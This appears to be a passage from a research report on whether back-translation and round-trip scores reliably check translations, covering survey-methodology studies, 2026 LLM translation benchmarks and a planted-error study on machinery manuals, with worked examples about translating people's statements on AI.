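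This result agrees with what Behr found in the European survey. A committee discusses the translation itself and can improve it directly, while a back-translation at best gives someone a reason to look at the translation again. But the result comes from one questionnaire, and how much a committee helps depends on who sits on it.

Coulthard ran a smaller trial of his own with a questionnaire about physical activity. Two expert translators each produced a version and then worked on a joint one. He had a preliminary draft translated back, but comparing it with the original revealed no new problems and missed many that the translators had already discussed. He calls this a demonstration rather than a scientific experiment, which is fair, since it involved two translators and he already opposed back-translation.

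Coulthard's second demonstration supported his argument less well. It used a simplified procedure without back-translation, and the translation was not good enough. He blames one translator, who was either not an expert or not behaving professionally, and concludes that expert translators are indispensable. But a team that can't read the language may not know whether it has hired an expert, which is part of why it needs a check.

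Behr and Hanke planned a more direct test. For one German version of a questionnaire, one translator would translate the English items, another would translate them back, and a panel would compare the two English texts and suggest corrections. The other version would come from team translation, in which several people translate, review and settle the wording together. Two assessors would look for errors in both German texts and judge how well they read, without knowing which procedure had produced which. Behr and Hanke would then give the two versions to different respondents in a web survey and compare their answers, the questions they skipped and the time they took.

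Behr and Hanke expected back-translation and team translation to do equally well on simple items if experienced survey translators did the work. They expected team translation to do better where the exact wording matters, as in the personality item "I hold grudges", or where an item's writers had only one country in mind. Most value statements would be among these harder items. Behr and Hanke presented only the study design and had no data yet. They acknowledged its main weakness, which is that a difference between the two versions may reflect the translators and not the procedure.

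### The criticism and the defence

The central objection is that the comparer checks only the back-translation against the original, so, as Behr and Hanke point out, nobody assesses the translation in the language that respondents will read. A question can be clumsy, too formal or slightly ridiculous in German and still produce an excellent English back-translation.

Back-translation may even encourage clumsy translations. Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg (1998), in *Questionnaires in Translation*, observe that survey translators often copy the words and sentence structure of the original, and suggest that the use of back-translation as a test may be one of the reasons. cApStAn, a company that verifies survey and test translations, reports that the method too often produces a version that is easy to translate back but sometimes awkward to read. cApStAn sells an alternative, so it isn't neutral,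 but its claim is plausible because a translator who knows that someone will compare the back-translation with the original has a reason to choose wording that will come back unchanged.

Suppose a German participant writes "Die KI sollte die Kirche im Dorf lassen". This literally means "The AI should leave the church in the village" and is an idiom for keeping a sense of proportion. The literal translation would baffle most English readers, but it translates back into exactly the same German sentence. "The AI should keep things in proportion" is a much better translation, but it will probably come back as something about "Verhältnismäßigkeit" (proportionality), and a strict comparer will flag it. A team that uses this check to choose between two translation systems may choose the worse one.

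Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg argue that a question's meaning depends on its context and on how respondents interpret it, so a translation that closely matches the original wording may still fail to convey what the researcher meant to ask. They also expect respondents to react differently to a questionnaire that reads like a translation. Comparing two texts in the original language can't reveal either problem. Researchers have to put the question to speakers of the target language, for instance by interviewing them about how they understood it.

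Defenders of back-translation can answer that these objections apply mainly to teams that use no other check. In *Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires*, Kulis, Whittaker and colleagues (2017) describe a consensus among leading organisations that work on patient-reported outcomes, the questionnaires in which patients describe their own health, that reviewing the back-translation is an important step. In their procedure, this review follows the forward translation and precedes testing on a small group and a final review. Consensus is not evidence that the step adds anything, and the experiment by Epstein and colleagues suggests that it may not add much. Still, the later steps give the team other chances to find an error that the back-translation missed.

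The strongest practical argument for back-translation is that it documents a translation for the people who own the questionnaire, who often can't read its translations but have to approve them. Even cApStAn allows that a reviewer can use it to document possible problems for them. Sinaiko and Brislin thought its main benefit was insight into the translators' work. It showed, for example, that translators who had no Vietnamese word for "tachometer" had described it as a "rotation measuring device". For this purpose, the back-translator should not try to make the text sound better. In their planned experiment, Behr and Hanke would have told back-translators to record the German faithfully, without improving it.

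Sometimes researchers also have no better option than back-translation. Coulthard describes a 1963 survey in Laos for which the researcher could find nobody competent to translate from English into Lao. He had the questionnaire translated from English into Thai and then into Lao, and back by the same route. Some questions came back significantly different, so he revised the English and looked for problems in every version. Four translations create many chances for false alarms, but without the back-translation he might not have noticed any problems.

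The argument from documentation works for a project's questions but much less well for participants' answers. The team can already read the translated answers, and back-translating them only adds a second text in the language the team can't read.

Current guidance differs by field. In the survey guidelines by Harkness and colleagues, the chapter on assessing translations recommends five approaches:

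- review within a translation team
- checks by outside verifiers
- a coding system that compares formal features of the questions, such as the number of answer options
- group discussions and interviews with the target population
- statistical analysis of the answers

Back-translation isn't among them. Health research, where Kulis and colleagues report the consensus in its favour, has kept it as one step of several.

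## Do round-trip scores predict translation quality?

Survey researchers mostly asked whether a round trip finds the errors in a particular questionnaire. Machine translation researchers have asked more generally whether the score of the returned text rises and falls with the quality of the forward translation.

Researchers can use a round-trip score to rank translation systems by their average over many sentences (the system level) or to judge a single translated sentence (the sentence level). Almost all the recent evidence in favour of round trips is at the system level. Checking whether one participant's statement was translated correctly requires a score that works at the sentence level.

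### Free online translators in 2005

Specialists already distrusted round trips in 2005, but Somers found little or no published evidence against them, so he ran two experiments. He accepted that one sentence proves nothing, as his "tit for tat" example shows. But he thought it reasonable to suppose that the average round-trip score over a longer text would still reflect the system's quality.

For the first experiment, Somers took four texts of about 100 sentences each. Two were French tourist pages about Marseilles and the ski resort of Barèges, and two came from the proceedings of the European Parliament. Five free online services translated each text and then translated their own output back, which gave 20 pairs of forward and return translations. He scored them with BLEU, which measures word overlap, comparing the forward translations with human ones and the returned texts with the originals.

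BLEU scores for the forward and round-trip translations had a correlation of −0.04, so the round-trip scores did not predict the forward scores. For two of the texts, the service with the best forward translation ranked fourth or fifth out of five on the round trip. The returned text also often scored higher than the forward translation, especially when the forward translation was poor.

Somers attributes this to the services translating word for word when they couldn't analyse a sentence. The return step did the same and recovered most of the original words, though in a jumbled order, and BLEU counts matching words even when the sentence makes no sense. One sentence, which welcomed a Russian court's decision to acquit a man, came back from German beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts it released". It kept about two thirds of the original words, so it would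 have scored about 59 out of 100 on its own.

The second experiment tested whether a round trip can show which texts are easy to translate. Somers compared three of the earlier texts with three easy ones: the story of Goldilocks, Canadian weather forecasts and phrases for tourists. The easy texts had better forward scores, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six. This time the correlation was −0.31.

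Somers concluded that round trips were good for "absolutely nothing", but his own figures are less damning. He also used the F-score, a different measure of word overlap, which gave correlations of 0.61 in the first experiment and 0.59 in the second. He called 0.61 "nowhere near useful", but it is about as strong as the 0.58 correlation on Guam between the back-translation error count and the errors that bilingual readers found. The second experiment had only six texts, too few for either of its correlations to mean much.

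Somers had some doubt about the result. He wrote that it applied only to automatic scoring and that he would have liked to repeat the experiments with people rating how intelligible the translations were.

### Human ratings and neural systems

Aiken and Park (2010), in *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation*, used human ratings. They chose ten English passages, ranging from a children's story to an academic paragraph on education in developing countries. A fluent Korean speaker and Google Translate each translated the passages into Korean. Google Translate then translated both Korean versions back into English, and one native English speaker rated how comprehensible the results were, from 0 to 100.

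Aiken and Park call the English that came from the human Korean the "one-way" translation, and the English that came from Google's Korean the round trip. The ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.65, and they concluded that a round trip is a good predictor of one-way accuracy. Somers dismissed a correlation of 0.61, which is only slightly lower, so part of the dispute is about how strong a correlation has to be before it is useful.

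A bigger problem with the 0.65 is that nobody rated Google's Korean. The rater saw only English, and Google had produced both English texts from Korean. The correlation may therefore show only that some passages are harder than others to translate from Korean, whoever wrote the Korean. A project also translates its Korean participants' answers from Korean to English, but it doesn't have an English original like the one that started the round trip in this experiment.

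Their data do support Somers's doubts about automatic scoring. BLEU scores did not correlate significantly with the human ratings, either for one-way translations (−0.31) or for round trips (−0.07). His first result may therefore reflect the limits of BLEU as much as those of round trips.

Aiken and Park also compared languages. In one study, 240 business students rated the English of 15 comments about campus parking after a round trip through one of 32 languages. In two one-way studies, people rated phrases such as "My hovercraft is full of eels" after a single translation from the same languages into English. The round-trip ranking had no significant correlation with either one-way ranking, though Aiken and Park wrote that the rankings seemed to correlate well. Lithuanian came 8th out of 32 on the round trip, but 31st in one one-way study and joint last in the other. The round-trip and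 one-way studies used different sentences, so it's hard to say whether the round trip or the choice of phrases caused the mismatch.

*Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers a different explanation for the poor early results. Statistical translation systems, the generation before today's neural ones, often copied words they couldn't translate straight into the output. These words then came back unchanged and counted as matches. Suppose a German participant wants "Mitbestimmung" (employees having a formal say in how their company is run) before an employer introduces AI. A system that can't translate the word leaves it in German in the English sentence. It is still "Mitbestimmung" after the translation back into German, so it counts as a perfect match even though it was never translated.

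Neural systems don't have this copying mechanism, and Zhuo and colleagues found that round-trip scores do help predict the scores of these systems' forward translations. Round-trip scores also improved a quality-estimation model, which estimates how good a translation is without a correct one for comparison. This suggests that a round trip provides some information about translation quality that other signals don't.

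*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* cites this paper and Moon, Cho and Park's *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) as confirmation that round trips are an effective way to evaluate systems without reference translations.

The copying explanation is plausible, but it can't account for everything Somers saw. In his example about the Russian court, the service did translate the sentence into German, but badly, and it still scored well on return. Errors can also cancel out without any copying. An English reader will notice a stray "Mitbestimmung" but has no reason to suspect a fluent English sentence that says the wrong thing.

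### What the correlation of 0.94 measures

Two benchmarks from 2026 use round trips to compare language models. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* introduced the first, Lost in Translation, which contains 200 English texts, including abstracts, slang and passages whose meaning depends on politeness or implication. Each text is translated through four languages and back into English in eight different chains, which makes 1,600 samples. One chain runs through Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and another through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic.

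A language model compares the returned English with the original and deducts points from 100: 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passes if it scores at least 80, so it can pass with four major errors, which include mistranslations that alter the meaning. This is acceptable for comparing models on whole paragraphs, but it would be very lenient for a one-sentence value statement.

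The paper's most striking figure is a rank correlation of 0.94 with LMArena, a site where users vote on answers from different models. It comes from separate, ordinary round trips through seven languages, including German, Korean and Spanish, rather than from the chains.

It also rests on only six configurations: three models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B), each with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons before it answers. The formula for a rank correlation shows how little data this is. If d is the difference between a configuration's two ranks and n is the number of configurations,

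ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For six configurations, a correlation of 0.94 means that Σd² = 2, so the round trips put them in the same order as LMArena's users did, except that two neighbours were swapped. Six configurations can be ordered in 720 ways. One matches the users' order exactly and five differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so a random order would do at least this well 6 times in 720, or 0.8% of the time. This agrees with the paper's p-value of 0.008.

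The result is probably not a fluke, but it is less solid than "almost perfect correlation" suggests. The six configurations form three closely related pairs, so they aren't really six independent tests. The paper notes the small number and presents the correlations as showing a direction, to be read alongside the other evidence. A benchmark of translated mathematics problems had a correlation of −0.09 with the same votes, and one of regional knowledge questions had −0.26. Round-trip scores look like a better guide than either benchmark for choosing a model to use in many languages.

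But LMArena's users vote on answers to their own questions, not on translations. A user in Seoul who asks for a recipe in Korean picks the clearer or more helpful answer, and a model that gives better answers may well translate better too. The correlation of 0.94 shows that models with higher round-trip scores tend to be more useful in other languages. Nobody in this comparison rated forward translations, so the correlation doesn't establish that those models translate more accurately.

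### Who scored the translations in the middle

The paper also addresses the classical objection that a good back-translation can hide a bad translation. It describes a second set of 60 English sentences, 12 each for idioms, words with several meanings, shifts in tone, confusing syntax and abstract uses of physical words. These went through the same eight chains, for 480 samples. The models passed 41% of them on average, compared with about 53% in the main set. Idioms were the hardest, with 35% passing. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between average scores on the two sets. The paper concludes that round trips with current models largely overcome the classical criticisms.

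Agreement between the two rankings doesn't show that round-trip scores predict translation quality, because both scores come from comparing the original English with the returned English. If a model's return steps tend to hide its errors, they may do so in both sets, and the rankings will still agree. Testing for this would require scoring the translations themselves and comparing those scores with the round-trip scores.

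The researchers read some of the intermediate translations but report no scores for them, and they don't say how often models kept awkward wording or corrected it. The low pass rate for idioms shows that the method detects many failures, but it can't show how many the method missed, because those were counted as passes.

A chain of four languages is probably harder to pass by luck than a single round trip. An error in the Japanese disappears only if a later step undoes it, and no later step translates Japanese directly into English. But this doesn't help a project that needs to check a one-step translation of German statements into English. The paper acknowledges that the chains also make it hard to tell how well a model handles any one language.

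The second benchmark is M-GATE, which Burkert and colleagues at the language-services company RWS published in August 2026. It covers 53 models in 82 configurations and uses single round trips, so each score applies to one language. The tested model translates in both directions, with the back-translation done in a separate request without context.

The three models that act as judges rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. They see the two English texts and usually a note on what the original is meant to convey. The three professionals saw the same material, also without the translation in between. The correlation of 0.78 between the two groups is therefore good evidence that the models can replace people in comparing two English texts, but it doesn't show whether the Thai or the German was correct.

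Burkert and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they admit that errors can cancel out. They defend the method by citing Aiken and Park for a correlation between round-trip scores and one-way quality, and the Lost in Translation paper for the scores' agreement with human preferences. So the defence relies on ten passages whose Korean machine translations nobody rated, and on votes about chat answers. M-GATE could supply better evidence, because Burkert and colleagues have stored all the forward translations and say they may analyse them later.

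### What the models preserved and what they lost

M-GATE's hardest sentences show which kinds of meaning a round trip tends to lose. The first version of the test was too easy, so Burkert and colleagues tried 133 new sentences with seven languages. A leading model handled most of the difficulties they had expected. Numbers, idioms, counterfactuals and modal force (the difference between "should" and "must") nearly all came back intact.

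That is encouraging for value statements, but a model that scores near the maximum for modal force may have translated "must" correctly, or it may have weakened the word in the translation and restored it in the back-translation. The check on machinery manuals missed most such errors when it used one back-translator, and the M-GATE scores don't show which of the two happened.

The round trip most consistently lost information about who did what. These losses occurred in passages with two people of the same gender, where only common sense shows whom a pronoun refers to. The back-translations kept the events but often omitted the person responsible. In Burkert and colleagues' example, "she dismissed his concerns" returns as "the concerns were dismissed". This happened with both well-resourced and poorly resourced languages.

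Value statements are often about who should act. If a participant writes that her doctor should overrule the AI when the two disagree, her point is the doctor's authority, which is lost in a version that says only "the AI should be overruled". A comparer can see this loss in the returned text, but the team won't know which step caused it. The forward translation may have wrongly dropped the doctor. Or it may have been correct Japanese, which often omits a subject that is clear from context, and the return step may have failed to restore it.

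M-GATE leaves out deliberately ambiguous sentences. A translator usually has to choose one meaning, so these sentences score badly for every model and don't help to rank them. Leaving them out is sensible for a benchmark, but participants often write ambiguous sentences without meaning to. In the Spanish sentence "La IA debería respetar su decisión", "su" can mean "his", "her", "their" or, in polite address, "your", and a translator into English has to pick one. Whichever the translator picks, the back-translation will probably use "su" again. A project might then count a statement about patients' decisions as one about the reader's own, even though the back-translation matches the original exactly.

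The benchmark also has a grammar test, in which models decide whether a sentence in one of 30 languages contains an error. Across models, the grammar and round-trip scores correlated at only 0.56. The GPT-5 models were among the best on the round trip but weak on grammar, while the Mistral models showed the opposite pattern. The linguists wrote the grammar sentences to fool language models, and the same models do much better on ordinary errors. Spotting an error is also a different skill from avoiding one. Still, a team that has a model translate its questions into Finnish shouldn't take a high round-trip score as proof that the model can distinguish good Finnish from bad.

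### English at both ends

Both benchmarks start and end in English, so they test the route a project's questions take but not the route participants' statements take. Burkert and colleagues say their design doesn't measure how a model's translations into English differ from its translations out of English.

Comparing English with English is a practical choice because it makes the judging inexpensive and, as the 0.78 suggests, fairly reliable. For a statement in Hindi, the judges would have to work in Hindi, and neither benchmark shows how well they would do that. Burkert and colleagues chose English partly because earlier research found that language models judge inconsistently in other languages, especially those with little training data.

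The texts also differ from what participants write. Two language models drafted the M-GATE sentences in standard American English, and experts revised them. Lost in Translation does include informal English, which was by far the hardest category for the models. On average, 31% of the slang and colloquial texts passed, compared with 62% of those that tested basic meaning. Answers to open questions probably resemble the informal texts more than the edited ones.

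The language affects round-trip scores even more. On the harder half of M-GATE's sentences, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. Scores correlated strongly with the amount of web text in each language (r = 0.86). These figures combine errors in both directions, so they don't show how well models translate Fijian into English. A low score may come mostly from errors in translating into Fijian, and a project that only collects Fijian answers would never use that step.

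### Ranking systems and certifying a sentence

Aiken and Park's ten passages show that round-trip scores can be close to one-way scores on average but far from them on individual passages. The two average ratings were only half a point apart on a 100-point scale because larger differences between the passages' scores cancelled out. A passage about a small witch looking for a house scored 75 one way and 45 on the round trip, while two others scored 20 points higher on the round trip than one way.

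M-GATE's judges are also more reliable over many sentences than on one. On a single round trip, the average of the three judges differed from that of the three professionals by 0.69 points on the five-point scale, where one point separates meaning that survived fully from meaning that lost some nuance. Over thousands of round trips, random differences mostly cancel out, and a constant difference doesn't affect the ranking.

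The same thing happens with missed errors. As before, let w be the share of wrong translations, m the miss rate and a the false alarm rate. The share of statements that the check flags is

f = w(1 − m) + (1 − w)a = a + w(1 − m − a)

If m and a are the same for every system, f rises with w whenever m + a is below 1. So any check that is better than useless will rank the systems correctly, given enough sentences. Take three imaginary systems and a check that misses half of all wrong translations and flags a tenth of the correct ones:

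| System | Wrong translations | Flagged | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 12% | 2.8% |
| B | 10% | 14% | 5.8% |
| C | 20% | 18% | 12.2% |

Round-trip scores rank the systems with a rank correlation of 1, but the check misses half of each system's errors, and almost four out of five flags for system A are false alarms. Scores can therefore correlate highly with translation quality across systems and still be too unreliable for checking a single sentence.

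Even ranking A and B reliably takes a lot of data. With 100 sentences, A would get about 12 flags and B about 14, and chance could easily reverse that order. Making a reversal unlikely would take several thousand sentences.

The ranking also depends on m being similar for all the systems, which is doubtful when each system translates its own output back, as in M-GATE. Suppose system D makes as many errors as C but is so good at undoing them that the check misses 90% of them. The check will flag only 10% of D's translations, so D will rank above A despite making four times as many errors.

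To find out how reliably a round-trip score shows that a single sentence is translated well, researchers need to compare the score with the judgement of someone who has read the same translation. The study of Pali scriptures had both, but neither 2026 benchmark includes a reader's judgement.

Until a project has both for its own languages, round trips will be more useful for choosing a translation system than for approving individual statements. In the table, a statement from system C that has passed the check is more likely to be wrong (12%) than an unchecked statement from system A (5%).

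## How can a wrong translation come back right?

A wrong translation can come back right when both steps pair the same wrong words, because the return step then reverses the first error. It can also come back right when the return step produces what the original probably said instead of what the translation says. Someone comparing the back-translation with the original sees the same match in both cases.

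### Cancelling errors

In Somers's example, "tit for tat" became meaningless Portuguese but came back intact because of a cancelling error. The online service had apparently taken "tit" for the bird, and on the way back it translated the Portuguese word for the bird as "tit". The return step only had to use the same word pairing as the forward step, and needed no information about what English speakers usually say.

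Repair needs no shared mistake. Take the German participant whose "sollte nicht" (should not) became "An AI must not contradict parents" and came back as "sollte nicht". The two steps may share a wrong pairing, or the return step may have produced the phrase that people usually write in such sentences. One way to find out is to give the return step a correct translation as well:

| English given to the return step | Result if the steps swap the two phrases | Result if the return step repairs |
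|---|---|---|
| "An AI must not contradict parents" | "sollte nicht" | "sollte nicht" |
| "An AI should not contradict parents" | "darf nicht" | "sollte nicht" |

If both steps swap the phrases, the return step still translates them differently, so a correct translation comes back wrong. If the return step instead repairs the error, both English sentences come back as the same German sentence, so the back-translation no longer shows which English sentence the project will count.

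Using a different translator for the return step may expose errors that a single translator makes in both directions, which cancel out. *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation* (2024) tested this with Italian and Ladin, a small Romance language of the Dolomites, and got worse round trips when a different model did the return step. Shared errors that had been cancelling out would explain this, but the second model may just have handled the first one's output less well. Changing translators helps less when the return step repairs a mistake, since the new translator may have learned the same conventions.

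### Repair as a reasonable guess

Suppose the return step receives a translation y and has to produce the original x. By Bayes' rule,

p(x|y) ∝ p(y|x) p(x)

Here p(y|x) is the chance that a translator who started from x would write y, and p(x) is how common x is in texts of this kind. A candidate x can therefore score highest because it fits the translation well, or because it is common enough to make up for a poor fit.

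*Language Models not just for Pre-training* (2020) describes translation systems that calculate the two terms separately, with one model scoring the fit and a language model scoring how likely the output is as a sentence. An ordinary system learns p(x|y) directly from examples, but it also learns from them which sentences are common.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A manual exists in English and Estonian, and translators turn an English "must" into an Estonian "should" 5% of the time. They translate "should" correctly 90% of the time. The return step now receives an Estonian sentence with "should":

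| Share of English originals with "must" | Weight of "must" | Weight of "should" | Probability that the original said "must" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025 | 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.450 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 | 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.090 | 33% |
| 98% | 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 | 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 | 73% |

In the last row, 1,000 English sentences produce 67 Estonian ones with "should". Of these, 49 are mistranslations of "must" and 18 are correct. A system that always writes the most probable original will write "must" for all 67. The check then passes all 49 wrong translations and flags all 18 correct ones.

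"Must" is the best available guess about the original. But a back-translation check has to show what the translation means, and the most probable original can be a poor guide to that.

People make the same kind of guess. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* applies the formula to readers and listeners, who must allow for slips of the tongue and background noise. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* reports that in several experiments participants often took "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. According to *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), this happens because giving things to people is so common that participants favor that meaning over the literal one. Researchers dispute whether people misread such sentences or read them correctly and make the mistake afterwards. Either way, a back-translator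 who made the same mistake would probably write down the sensible sentence.

Hiding the original from the back-translator helps prevent this, and Innovations for Poverty Action's *Survey Translation and Back Translation* recommends withholding the intent behind the questions too. But someone who has translated many health questionnaires still has a good idea of what questions the next one will contain.

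### Planted errors in machinery manuals

Oksanen's study of machinery manuals, published in October 2026, measured how often a back-translator hides known errors. It used 12 manuals from one manufacturer, the Kverneland Group, for farm implements such as rakes and seed drills. Each manual existed in 16 to 26 languages. Oksanen kept two manuals for testing and planted 5,332 errors in their translations into 24 languages, with one error in each sentence or paragraph. He used fixed rules to change numbers and units, a language model to plant the other errors, and another model to check them.

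The back-translator was EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct, an open model for European languages that is small by current standards, with 1.7 billion parameters. Oksanen tested it as released and again after fine-tuning (further training) on 198,030 pairs of translated and English passages from the other ten manuals. For comparison, Oksanen also used the same model as a checker that read the English text and the translation together and reported any difference. The checker was likewise tested before and after its own fine-tuning.

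For back-translation, a set of rules counted an error as detected only if it was still visible in the English, for instance if the back-translation had "should" where the manual had "must". The table gives the percentages detected, with averages of three training runs for the fine-tuned models:

| Planted error | Number planted | Back-translation before | Back-translation after | Checker before | Checker after |
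|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 1,094 | 97 | 93 | 26 | 85 |
| Changed unit | 383 | 100 | 88 | 15 | 62 |
| Opposite word ("on" for "off") | 1,098 | 70 | 60 | 17 | 93 |
| Weakened obligation ("should" or "may" for "must") | 756 | 94 | 30 | 20 | 96 |
| Removed negation | 988 | 85 | 66 | 28 | 98 |
| Removed condition ("after cleaning") | 1,013 | 54 | 56 | 3 | 97 |
| All planted errors | 5,332 | 81 | 65 | 19 | 91 |

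Fine-tuning the back-translator affected weakened obligations most. The share that came back with the original obligation restored rose from 3% to 62%, and the share that came back garbled, with neither the original nor the planted wording, rose from 3% to 8%. In one example, the English manual had "Used oil must be collected and disposed of." The planted Estonian version weakened "must" to "should", but the fine-tuned model returned "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company."

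The prompt instructed the model not to "correct, complete or improve" the content. Before fine-tuning, the model mostly followed this instruction, which fits the argument in Lost in Translation that models which follow instructions well tend to leave errors visible. But after fine-tuning, the same instruction did not stop the model from changing the content in these ways.

The totals should exclude the row on removed conditions, which Oksanen doesn't interpret because the automatic decision was unreliable there. Without that row, detection by back-translation falls from 87% to 67%.

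Changed numbers mostly stayed visible in the back-translation, and the formula suggests a possible reason. Translators usually copy numbers, so a 300 in the translation is strong evidence of a 300 in the original, and many numbers are plausible in a manual. But only a few verbs commonly express an obligation, and one of them is far more common than the others.

### Better scores and worse detection

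The back-translator's quality scores rose even as it got worse at revealing errors. Its score on chrF, which measures how many short sequences of letters two texts share, rose from 50.9 to 70.7. Its score on COMET, a model that rates translations against a reference, rose from 80.0 to 84.9. Both measures compared the back-translation of the unmodified manuals with the English version, so a model that restores the usual English wording scores well.

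Most of the gain came from text that was also in the training manuals. Manuals for similar machines share many passages, and 69% of the passages in one test manual and 42% in the other appeared word for word in the training manuals. On new text, chrF rose only from 48.5 to 50.6, and the share of back-translations that a separate model judged to mean the same as the English fell from 80.5% to 67.8%.

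The training pairs also made the model more likely to produce "must". In 40% of the pairs where the English contained an obligation such as "must", a faithful back-translation of the other language would not have contained one. Many of these differences were harmless, since a translator may write "check the oil" for "the oil must be checked". But they trained the model to treat a missing "must" in the translation as weak evidence about the English. In terms of the formula, fine-tuning raised both the probability that an original contains "must" and the probability that such an original has a translation without it.

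Oksanen predicted before seeing the results that fine-tuning would hide more errors in text close to the training manuals, and it did. The fine-tuned models restored 71% to 73% of weakened obligations in such text, compared with 37% to 49% in new text, so part of the effect probably comes from memory of particular sentences. But before fine-tuning, the model restored only 3% in new text, so it must also have learned something general about how manuals are written. More training made detection worse, and models from an earlier run, which Oksanen describes as overtrained, detected only 17% of weakened obligations.

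Oksanen also read 117 back-translations without knowing which version of the model had produced them, and judged whether each matched the original English or the English with the planted error. Where the planted error weakened an obligation, it was visible in 9 of 9 back-translations from the untuned model and in 0 of 9 from a fine-tuned one. These samples are small, but the difference is in the same direction as in the automatic results.

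Clef, an automatic judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer, gave very different results when it compared the original English with the back-translation to decide whether they meant the same. It treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as equivalent, and agreed with Oksanen on only 44% of the weakened obligations. With Clef as the comparer, fine-tuning raised detection of planted errors by only 4 points. A team that relied on such a comparer would miss many weakened obligations even when the back-translator had preserved them, and wouldn't notice when it stopped preserving them.

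### What a pass was worth before and after

The miss rate for weakened obligations was 6% before fine-tuning and 70% after. The best available figures for the false alarm rate are the shares of unmodified passages that the rules flagged, 24% before fine-tuning and 17% after. These are approximate because the rules covered every kind of difference and some of the unmodified translations may have been wrong.

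Suppose a team checks 1,000 translated obligations, of which 100 are too weak. The formula for errors among passed statements then gives:

| Back-translator | Flags | Passes | Weakened obligations among the passes | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 310 | 690 | 6 | 0.9% |
| After fine-tuning | 183 | 817 | 70 | 8.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the check reduces the error rate from 10% to about 1%, but it raises 310 flags. After fine-tuning, it removes very few errors. Yet everything the team can see has improved, with higher quality scores and fewer flags. The overtrained models missed 83% of weakened obligations, so they caught only 17%. If they also flagged 17% of correct translations, the check would be useless, because a flag would be equally likely whether or not the translation was wrong.

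### The checker that read both texts

The checker reads the translation itself, so back-translation can't hide errors by repairing them. Fine-tuning raised its detection rate from 19% to 91% for planted errors and from 20% to 96% for weakened obligations. It was trained on 17,295 examples, about half of which contained a planted error that it had to report, while the back-translator was trained to reproduce the English text. Oksanen considers this difference a plausible cause of the opposite results, but the training data and the method of selecting the best version also differed, so the study can't isolate its effect.

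The checker remained weak on kinds of changes it had not seen in training. It never caught a change in the unit of a tightening torque from "Nm" to "N", and it caught only 4% to 55% of numbers that had become ten times smaller, depending on the training run. A simple program that compared numbers and units caught all of these errors, but it also flagged 38% of harmless edits, such as changes to a thousands separator.

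The more serious problem was false alarms on real translations. Across all languages, the fine-tuned checker flagged only 3% of unmodified passages, but when Oksanen examined 20 that it had flagged in Finnish, 19 meant the same as the English. The remaining one had left out "whenever possible". In ten of the false alarms, the checker treated "tulee", a normal Finnish way of expressing an obligation, as "should". In the other nine, it reported a missing negation where the Finnish expressed the same restriction without one.

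The checker detected 91% of planted errors, but only 1 in 20 of its alerts was right. The planted errors differed from a correct translation in a single place, whereas human translators restructure whole sentences. A checker for value statements could have the same trouble when Finnish participants write "tulee", and might report differences in strength that aren't there.

### From manuals to value statements

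The study covers one small model and one manufacturer's manuals, and all its measured errors were planted. Many test passages were copies of training passages, which is normal for manuals but not for participants' answers. The return step also translated into English, whereas a German statement is translated back into German. The rates of 6% and 70% therefore don't carry over to value statements, and a project using a large general model may see much less repair.

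There is also evidence that general back-translators can be useful. Oksanen cites an experiment by Ki, Duh and Carpuat in which people who read only English decided whether English-to-Spanish translations were fit to share. Back-translation from a general system improved their decisions more than the other three kinds of feedback did. Neither this experiment nor Oksanen's used value statements.

What follows about them is an inference from the mechanism. Repair should hide errors most where the participant's original was conventional, because the return step can then produce the right sentence from a wrong translation. Correct translations of unusual views should draw more false alarms, because the same tendency changes them into something more usual. In an extreme, constructed case, one English sentence produces both outcomes:

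| Participant writes | Project reads | Back-translation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eine KI darf keine persönlichen Daten weitergeben" (must not pass on personal data) | "An AI may pass on personal data" (wrong) | "Eine KI darf keine persönlichen Daten weitergeben" | Pass |
| "Eine KI darf persönliche Daten weitergeben" (may pass on personal data) | "An AI may pass on personal data" (right) | "Eine KI darf keine persönlichen Daten weitergeben" | Flag |

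The project would count the first participant as in favour of passing on data. If it discarded flagged statements, it would also lose the participant who really held that view.

A capable model will probably not add a negation to such a plain sentence. Back-translation is more likely to repair an error when the change is small, as between "must" and "should", or when the translation is clumsy enough to need interpretation. People who write about AI often use "should", so the back-translation may soften a mistaken "must", whereas the manual model strengthened a mistaken "should".

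The results from the manuals partly support this. The errors that the fine-tuned back-translator hid were concentrated in familiar text, and on new text it preserved the meaning of unmodified translations less often than before fine-tuning. But its alerts on all unmodified text fell from 24% to 17%, so the extra false alarms would affect unusual statements in particular and might not show up in the total. A project that fine-tuned its translator on statements from earlier rounds would most closely match the study's conditions.

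### Near-perfect scores on modal verbs

Repair also limits what to conclude from the near-perfect round trips for modal force that Burkert and colleagues found. Let q be the share of modal verbs that the forward step gets wrong and r the share of those errors that the return step repairs. If every correct translation comes back correctly, the share of sentences that come back intact is 1 − q + qr. Very different systems can then get the same score:

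| Wrong forward translations (q) | Share of them repaired (r) | Sentences that come back intact |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 98% |
| 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 40% | 95% | 98% |

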